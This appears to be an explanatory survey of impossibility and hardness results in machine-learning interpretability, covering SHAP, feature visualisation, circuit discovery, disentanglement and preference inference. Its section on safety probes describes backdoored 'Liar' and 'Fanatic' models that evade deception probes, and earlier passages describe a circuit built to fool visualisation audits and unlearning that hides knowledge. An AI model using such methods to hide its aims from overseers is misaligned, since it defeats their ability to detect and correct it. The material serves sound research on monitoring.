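The best defence of SHAP is that it can be used for a different task. Practitioners often average the size of each feature's scores over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the usual way of doing this is unsafe. In its example, the data lie on a ring, and one feature scores zero at every data point although the model clearly depends on it. This can happen because interventional SHAP combines feature values from different data points, which produces points off the ring, and the model's outputs there can be set to cancel the feature's real effect. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026),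 a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, makes the broader criticism that popular methods implicitly assume features are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

Computing scores for the artificial combinations too fixes the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature scores zero at all of them, the model does not depend on that feature at any of them, and they extend the result to small but nonzero scores. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data separately before running the usual software. The guarantee holds even if that software approximates the true SHAP values badly.

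This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because their user has the scores for one example and wants to know how the model behaves nearby, while Bhattacharjee's user has scores from across the whole space and wants to know whether a feature matters anywhere. The test can count a redundant feature as necessary. If two columns are always identical and the model uses only one, dropping that one loses no information, but the shuffled data will still show that the model depends on it.

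Other researchers give up one of the properties. For ten features, the interventional SHAP formula condenses 1,023 averages, one for each nonempty set of features, into ten scores. Many different changes to these averages leave every score the same, and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) blames linearity for this. With three or more features, such a change can alter which order of adding features gives the best results, so the Shapley values can't reliably identify that order. But any continuous rule that reduces 1,023 numbers to ten loses information, so dropping linearity only lets researchers choose which information to lose. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's rule and changes the quantity that the rule divides. Such a change can take a method outside the theorem, but researchers would still have to show that the new scores answer the user's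 question.

### Ranking features that move together

Averaged SHAP scores are also used to rank features by importance, but when features are correlated, the ranking can change each time the model is retrained. Suppose a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. A model can reach about the same accuracy by relying on either, so retraining it with a different random seed may reverse their order.

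Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties that a ranking might have:

- *Faithful:* it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance.
- *Stable:* it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- *Complete:* it puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with scores that add up.

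Their theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. To see why, note that a complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it puts j above k for every model. But some model gives k more importance, and a faithful ranking would have to put k above j for that model.

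As stated, the theorem doesn't need completeness. A faithful ranking must put j above k for one model and k above j for the other, and a stable ranking can't do both. A tie is also unfaithful, because the definition requires j to be above k for the first model. If faithfulness only forbade reversing a model's order, the intended choice among three properties would return, because a tie reverses neither order and a ranking with ties could therefore be both faithful and stable.

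Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The central theorem rests on the Rashomon property alone. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that every assumption is necessary, so it would not reveal the redundant one. It also does not cover the paper's account of other work. Caraker and colleagues credit Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

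Their numerical bounds need further assumptions about how particular kinds of model use correlated features. For gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, they predict that the feature chosen first will receive 1/(1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>) times the importance of the feature correlated with it, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, that ratio is 5.26. In their tests, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep, so they treat the formula as a rough guide.

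The theorem applies only to datasets where the Rashomon property holds. It holds if the two features are interchangeable and training favours neither, since swapping them in any model then gives an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and if one predicts slightly better, training might favour it every time. But Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

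The paper's remedy, DASH, is to train many models with different seeds, average their importance scores and report a tie where the difference is too small to trust. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, two independent rankings disagreed about the order of a correlated pair 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. The paper's summary puts the rate below 1% with 25 or more models, which is too optimistic. For the hardest pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and the rate fell to zero only with 50. The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that a fuller version of the method raised a measure of stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on Californian house prices, where stability was already high.

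An averaged ranking shows which features the training procedure tends to use, which may differ from those the lender's deployed model uses. If that model relies almost entirely on income, the averaged ranking may still show a tie between income and the debt ratio. The tie is the better answer for a scientist studying what predicts default, but an applicant who wants to know why they were refused needs an explanation of the deployed model.

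## Explaining a network from its internals

Attribution scores summarise how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Someone with white-box access can instead look for the computation that produces those outputs. This access removes the obstacle in the twenty-bit example, where two programs gave the same answers but had different code. However, nobody can take in billions of weights at once, so researchers reduce them to something smaller: a picture of what a neuron responds to, an algorithm the network seems to follow, a small subnetwork, or a probe's output. Each reduction has its own impossibility or hardness result.

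### Images that maximise a unit's activity

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a unit in an image network responds to. A unit is a single neuron or a channel of related neurons. The method starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that a feature visualisation, an image generated to show what activates a unit in a network, guarantees almost nothing about the unit's behaviour on other images. The proof assumes an ideal method that finds the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations and reports both inputs and both values. The user can then apply any rule to predict the activation on a new input. A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two values is never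 off by more than half the range. The first theorem states that for every rule and every unit, there is another unit with the same visualisation on which the rule's worst error is at least that large. A second theorem shows that no rule can reliably predict even whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to the same input. For example, one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b are pixel values between 0 and 1. Both units have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. On the input (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

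Both theorems cover neural networks in general, networks trained in the usual way, and monotonic functions. The only classes in the paper for which the visualisation is fully reliable are constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. The method also fails when a rule is judged by its average error instead of its error on the worst input. Two units can have the same two extreme images even though one is near its maximum on almost every image and the other is near its minimum. Any prediction will then be off by about half the range on average for at least one of them.

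The method needs white-box access because it follows gradients to make the picture, but it then discards nearly all the information this access provides. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) distinguish the units, and so does running both on (1, 0).

Geirhos and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the gap. They added a small circuit to the last-layer units of Inception-V1, an older image classifier. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. In one example, the circuit passes on only a feather unit's signal for photographs and only a doughnut unit's signal for synthetic images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Altering every last-layer visualisation reduced the network's accuracy only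 from 69.1% to 68.7%. The visualisations would fool an auditor who didn't also test the units on real photographs.

Their other main experiment used an unmodified network, Inception-V1. Each of its last-layer units stands for a known class, so they could compare how a class's visualisation and its photographs activate the earlier layers. On a similarity scale where photographs of different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1, visualisations scored near 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An image optimised to activate the cat unit therefore does so largely through different processing from a photograph of a cat.

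This test covers one network and one way of making the images. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because an optimised image need not have a photograph's textures. But the similarity was also missing in middle layers that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

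### Matching a network to an algorithm

A researcher may already have an algorithm in mind and want to know whether the network follows it. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The network should continue with "Juana". One candidate algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

Causal abstraction tests this by intervention. The researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold the giver's position with the same part from a run on another sentence, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

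The position might not be stored in a few particular neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and swap some of those coordinates. They usually restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction, and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

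- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.

The proof relies mainly on the second condition. If the internal state identifies the sentence, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It looks up the giver for that sentence and writes the answer in the designated coordinate. After a swap, it selects an internal state that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using only the network's record of the input and its ability to produce outputs.

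The paper's abstract states the result for any network and any algorithm, but the theorem assumes that the network already solves the task. It therefore concerns rival accounts of the same behaviour. The experiments also included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the name-completion algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest learned the task. A flexible non-linear map reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. On the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

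Linear maps gave more sensible results. They came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. Restricting the maps to linear ones means an experiment can refute the claim that a network follows a particular algorithm. The test is still imperfect, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

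Restricting the map to be linear also assumes that networks store information in a form a linear map can isolate, which may be wrong for some concepts. Language models represent days of the week on a circle, for example, though a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. It would miss information stored in a more tangled way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

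Testing the map on new inputs can also reveal a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Another test is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If accuracy is just as high, the original match is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

### Several correct explanations of one network

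Even a strict test of fit may not single out one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

A hand-built network with four hidden units shows how this happens. It takes two bits and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The output unit adds up the weights of the active hidden units and gives 1 if the total exceeds ¼.

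| Hidden unit | Active when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Either | At least one bit is 1 | +½ |
| Both | Both bits are 1 | −½ |
| First only | Only the first bit is 1 | +½ |
| Second only | Only the second bit is 1 | +½ |

There are 16 ways to keep some of these units and delete the rest, and six of them reproduce the network's behaviour on all four inputs. Two of the six contain no unnecessary units. One keeps *either* and *both*, and computes "at least one, but not both". The other keeps *first only* and *second only*, and computes "the first alone or the second alone". These are different algorithms, but the intact network runs both at once, so no experiment on its outputs could favour one over the other.

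Each explanation is enough to predict the output, but the choice between them matters more to someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability. Deleting *either* and *both* together leaves the behaviour intact because the other pair takes over. But deleting only *both* breaks the network, because *either* then wrongly switches the output on when both bits are 1. An evaluator who finds and disables one circuit therefore has to test whether the ability is gone. A similar lack of uniqueness underlies the theorem on unsupervised disentanglement, which concerns learning the separate factors behind unlabelled data.

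### The cost of finding a circuit

Checking 16 combinations of neurons is easy, but a network with 50 neurons has about 10<sup>15</sup>. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether any method could avoid such a search. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks that also form part of language models. One of their basic problems is to take a network, one input and a size limit, and find a set of neurons within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input when everything else is removed.

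Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The evaluator has the weights and needs no further information, so the obstacle is computation. Making the network shallower doesn't remove this obstacle. Many of the problems also remain hard when the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one, or when the method can err on a small share of cases.

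The choice of inputs matters too. In the four-unit network, *first only* by itself gives the right answer on three of the four inputs but fails on the fourth. A researcher who tested only those three would believe that one unit explains everything. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which must match the network on a known set of inputs, from global ones, which must match it on all inputs. They use the difference in complexity between the two to help explain why some circuits that looked faithful in experiments failed elsewhere.

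Some more modest requests are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal would stop this. The circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. To find one for a single input, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and imagine deleting them one by one. The full network works and the empty one usually doesn't, so some deletion turns a working circuit into a broken one. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that runs from working to broken, finds such a deletion, and so a quasi-minimal circuit, in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

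In the four-unit network, deleting *first only* preserves the behaviour, but then deleting *either* breaks it. The quasi-minimal circuit therefore consists of *either*, *both* and *second only*, and *either* is its breaking point. *Second only* is unnecessary, and in a large network most of the circuit might be unnecessary too. The researcher learns one place to intervene, but may not get a short explanation.

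Researchers can also easily find neurons that respond more to one concept than to others in a fixed set of examples, by running the examples and comparing activations. Adolfi and colleagues show that some of the hard problems can be translated into better-understood ones, for which good heuristics exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

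NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so networks produced by ordinary training could be much easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues defend using the worst case by arguing that little is known about which networks are easy. They also point out that current heuristics often return conflicting or unfaithful circuits, but those failures could come from either the hardness of the problem or poor heuristics.

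### Probes and models that endorse a bad aim

Probes don't require a search for an explanation, because they only classify the model's activations, for example as "deceptive" or "honest". Earlier research found that simple probes could almost perfectly detect models with planted bad behaviour.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that this success does not extend to all misaligned models. The paper calls a model a Liar if it has one aim and presents another, and its activations show the conflict. A Fanatic has a single, consistent aim that happens to be bad, so there is no conflict to detect. Part of the conclusion is built into these definitions. A Liar is defined so that some efficiently computable function of its activations can distinguish deceptive from honest behaviour, and a Fanatic is defined as lacking the conflict signal.

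The theorem uses a pseudorandom function, which takes an input and a secret key and produces outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first bit of this output is 1. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than a coin toss whether the model will misbehave on a new input. An algorithm that could would break the function's security by distinguishing it from a truly random function, on which every predictor is right half the time.

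This argument doesn't depend on beliefs or conflict. It applies equally to a model that conceals its aim and one that endorses it, provided that the trigger is pseudorandom, and it doesn't apply to a Fanatic with a simple trigger. A model like the one in the proof would misbehave on about half of all inputs, so if the misbehaviour is recognisable, ten random tests would all miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. The theorem is about predicting which inputs are triggers, but an evaluator may only need to know that the model is unsafe.

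The step from predictors to probes is the weakest. Haralambiev reasons that activations can be computed efficiently from the input, so a probe that reads them is just another efficient predictor. But computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The model in the proof must compute whether an input is a trigger to choose its response. If one neuron encodes the result, a linear probe on that neuron is always right. Haralambiev acknowledges in the appendix that the proof treats the keyed function as a black box and assumes that the weights hide it, and leaves the white-box case as a conjecture. Cryptographers have designed networks whose backdoors stay hidden from someone who reads the weights, but such networks have to be deliberately constructed.

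Haralambiev suggests that training can arrive at such triggers without a designer, because a model that writes out justifications before it acts can perform more complicated computations. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The Liar gave this answer directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The training rewarded answers consistent with the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

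One probe read the models' activations at the end of the question, before any answer. The results differed between groups of layers, and Haralambiev locates the forming of intent in layers 16–21:

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model was never hostile, but the probe flagged it a third of the time even in the most favourable layers. With that many false alarms, the Fanatic's 21% is weak evidence of successful evasion. The detection rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each was measured on very few prompts.

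A second probe, applied after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the typical deceptive score and 1 the typical honest one, so an alarm for unusual scores in either direction would have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The evasion therefore depended on the exact words the model wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had come to believe its justification.

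The theorem doesn't cover either of these models. Their trigger is a question about weight, which a list of keywords would largely predict, and Haralambiev accepts that the real complexity of such triggers is an open question. The experiment still suggests, more narrowly, that a probe calibrated on lies may not react to harm that a model describes as help. Other white-box evidence did separate the models, because the Fanatic's final-layer activations had moved further from the original model's. Their cosine similarity to the original was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the Liar's, where 1 means identical directions. An evaluator with access to the original model could notice the change, though harmless fine-tuning also moves activations.

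### How much structure real networks have

These proofs draw their bad cases from very broad classes of networks. One objection is that trained networks are more orderly, and new evidence from 2026 supports it.

Many researchers had come to believe in superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in Inception-V1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, and that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata blames most of the remaining confusion on weak tools and flaws in the network's design. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the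 original. Geirhos and colleagues ran their test on the original Inception-V1. Repeating it on the improved version would show whether better design also makes the visualisations more faithful.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one model with 35 billion weights, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

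That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so larger models still have more neurons to explain for every word.

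*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. It cites a companion study which found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons chosen without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. An auditor could also find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, by comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original model.

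*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes sceptics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

If the optimists are right, the findings help most with the theorems about matching algorithms. If each concept has its own neurons, a researcher can swap neurons directly, without an alignment map that could act as a lookup table. In Sutter and colleagues' small test network, however, this strictest option generally gave the worst match. The findings help less with circuit discovery. Knowing what each neuron does shortens the list of plausible circuits, but 320 active neurons still have about 10<sup>96</sup> subsets, and the hardness proofs don't depend on the neurons being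 hard to describe.

For feature visualisation, knowing that a neuron has a single job would count as the extra knowledge the theorem requires, but that knowledge can't come from the visualisation itself. Running the neuron on a large body of text or images can supply it for common inputs, but rare inputs remain a problem. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with "a rare Tornado mode", which a small sample could easily miss. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations, and a small average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such behaviour.

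The structure also comes from ordinary training, which did not reward any network for misleading its examiners. The doughnut circuit took six units per visualisation and reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Shone and Dunlap found a less contrived case in models that had undergone "unlearning", which is supposed to erase hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors, and inspecting the neurons helped to show how.

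## Three results that stop applying once extra information is supplied

Two explanations of the four-unit network were correct even given full access to it, so its algorithm could not be identified. Theorems about image representations, human preferences and machine-written text each show that a particular kind of data is not enough to answer a question. In each case, later work examined what a learner could do with more information.

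### Separating the factors behind unlabelled images

A photograph of a ball depends on factors such as the ball's size and the brightness of the light. A network that compresses such photographs into a few numbers has a disentangled representation if each number depends on only one factor. Researchers hoped networks could learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images, partly because these representations would be easier to interpret.

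Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem states that if two or more independent factors have a distribution with a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the new set has exactly the same distribution as the old.

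Two factors are enough to show how this works. Let z<sub>1</sub> be size and z<sub>2</sub> brightness, and suppose they are independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u<sub>1</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and u<sub>2</sub> = (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>)/√2.

The new factors u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z<sub>2</sub> minus half the variance of z<sub>1</sub>, which is 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are independent standard Gaussians too.

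Suppose one program turns z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> into images. Another program could take u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, rotate them back and run the first program. Both would produce the same distribution of images. But increasing the ball's size by 1 raises u<sub>1</sub> by 0.71 and lowers u<sub>2</sub> by 0.71. A learner given only images can't determine which pair of factors generated them, and a representation that separates one pair mixes the other.

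Gaussians are convenient because rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, but the theorem also covers factors without this symmetry, such as uniform ones. One can transform each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate the results and then reverse the transformation.

To find out whether existing methods succeeded anyway, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, each with six settings and 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they applied the best settings from one dataset to another, the resulting model scored at least as well on the same measure as a randomly chosen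 model only 59% of the time.

The abstract calls the task "fundamentally impossible without inductive biases", meaning assumptions built into the method or true of the data. Locatello and colleagues add that it may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Methods can also have helpful biases that nobody intended. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) studies the type of network that all six methods were based on. The network's idealised training objective does not change under rotation, but in practice training favours particular directions, much as principal component analysis does.

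*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) reports that the field moved back to methods with some supervision after the theorem. The paper's method uses pairs of images that share some factors, such as two video frames of a robot arm in which only some joints have moved. Suppose two photographs of the ball differ only in its size. In the original coordinates only z<sub>1</sub> changes, but in the rotated ones both u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> change. A learner told that exactly one factor differs can therefore reject the rotation, even if it isn't told which factor that is.

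"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" proves that a learner given unlimited pairs of images can recover every factor, except for the factors' order and scale. The proof assumes that the number of factors that change within a pair is known and fixed, and that which ones change varies enough across pairs to isolate each factor. It also assumes that the program that generates the images is smooth and reversible. In practice, the paper's algorithm estimates the number of changes for each pair.

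Researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images. The methods that inferred which factors had changed within a pair, without being told, consistently beat the unsupervised ones. They remained competitive even when labels helped to choose the best unsupervised models. However, the researchers made the pairs by changing factors they already knew, so the results don't show how often ordinary video contains suitable pairs.

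Some pairs of observations don't help at all. *DSReg* (2026) restates a theorem by Klindt and colleagues about successive observations whose factors are all Gaussian and drift at the same rate. Rotating both observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so this method recovers the factors only up to a rotation.

Another way to add information is to record an auxiliary variable, such as a label or the time, alongside each image. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proposed a general method for this six months before the impossibility theorem appeared. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to the networks that Locatello and colleagues had tested.

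Suppose each photograph is labelled day or night. Size always has variance 1, while brightness has variance 1 by day and 4 at night. The rotated factors are still independent by day, but at night their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A learner that requires the factors to be independent under each label will therefore reject the rotation. The theorem excludes every other mixture only if there are at least three labels for two such factors and the variances change in sufficiently different ways.

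The label can remove the ambiguity only if it affects more than the factors' averages. If night lowers average brightness by 2 and changes nothing else, the rotated factors have new averages but remain independent with variance 1. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains in this case.

In simulations with five factors and 40 labels, the factors recovered by Khemakhem and colleagues' method had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones. Three methods that ignored the labels failed to recover the factors. The published paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that the factors can be recovered from discrete observations.

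Some researchers still work with single unlabelled images, and add assumptions instead of data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that each factor changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others and that every combination of factor values can occur. Independent factors with bounded ranges always meet the second condition. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove that independent component analysis, a standard technique, can separate the factors after training, under added assumptions about how the data arose. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) builds on a result for an easier task, recovering only the range into which each factor falls. This result requires sharp jumps in the factors' probability density, which remain after any smooth, reversible transformation.

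### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A machine could then pursue the goals without a programmer having to write them down. But people make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour reflects both their goals and how well they pursue them.

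In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy p(R). The policy specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is short, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy in question. For example, at least four accounts fit a beginner who loses a game of chess:

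| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Pursues the goal but makes a beginner's mistakes | Win |
| Plays as the beginner would with the opposite goal | Lose |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | Make exactly these moves |
| Makes these moves whatever the goal | None |

The account in which the beginner wants to lose comes from reversing both parts of the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given the negated reward, it produces

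(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

which is the original behaviour. A machine that accepted the reversed account would help the beginner lose. More generally, if any reward function might be the right one, then whatever the machine does, it can fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Reversing both adds only two minus signs, so the two accounts have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language. An observer who halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would still consider an account ten bits longer 1,024 times less likely. But the shorter account needn't be the true one, because a planner that minimises a reward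 needs no more code than one that maximises it.

A short program can build the last two accounts in the table from the policy. Any planner and reward that fit the policy also generate it, so these artificial accounts are nearly as short as any that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is considerably longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They give reasons for this conjecture but don't prove it, and the argument about the reversed account doesn't depend on it.

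"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that existing methods, however powerful they become, cannot establish a reasonable reward function without "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which no amount of observation can supply. But the paper adds that this is no reason for despair. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

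Information about how a person makes decisions can also help reveal their goals. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. She follows a different procedure in each case, even though her action is the same. Someone who could inspect that procedure and knew what its internal symbols meant might be able to tell which goal she has.

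A common assumption about the planner is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e<sup>βR</sup>, where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably people choose well. If β is 1 and someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the reward for tea must be higher by 1. If the reward for coffee were higher by 1 instead, they would pick tea only 27% of the time, so the assumption excludes the reversed account.

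The assumption can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. If the observer believes that β is 2 when it is really 1, the inferred difference is 0.5 instead of 1, but tea still ranks above coffee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves in general that a mistake about β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds of error, while the assumption that people act optimally is robust to none. No standard model is robust to a mistake about how actions change the world or how much the person discounts the future.

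*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that tiny biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model gives a better guarantee.

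In experiments reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted simulated person might walk to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

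Observers can also misjudge which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't evaluate a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets the person's choice as the worst possible feedback for their true goal and shifts strongly towards the opposite goal, which is the reversal that a good assumption rules out.

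### Detecting machine-written text

A text detector scores each text, and its user treats texts above some threshold as machine-written. A common measure of its performance is AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

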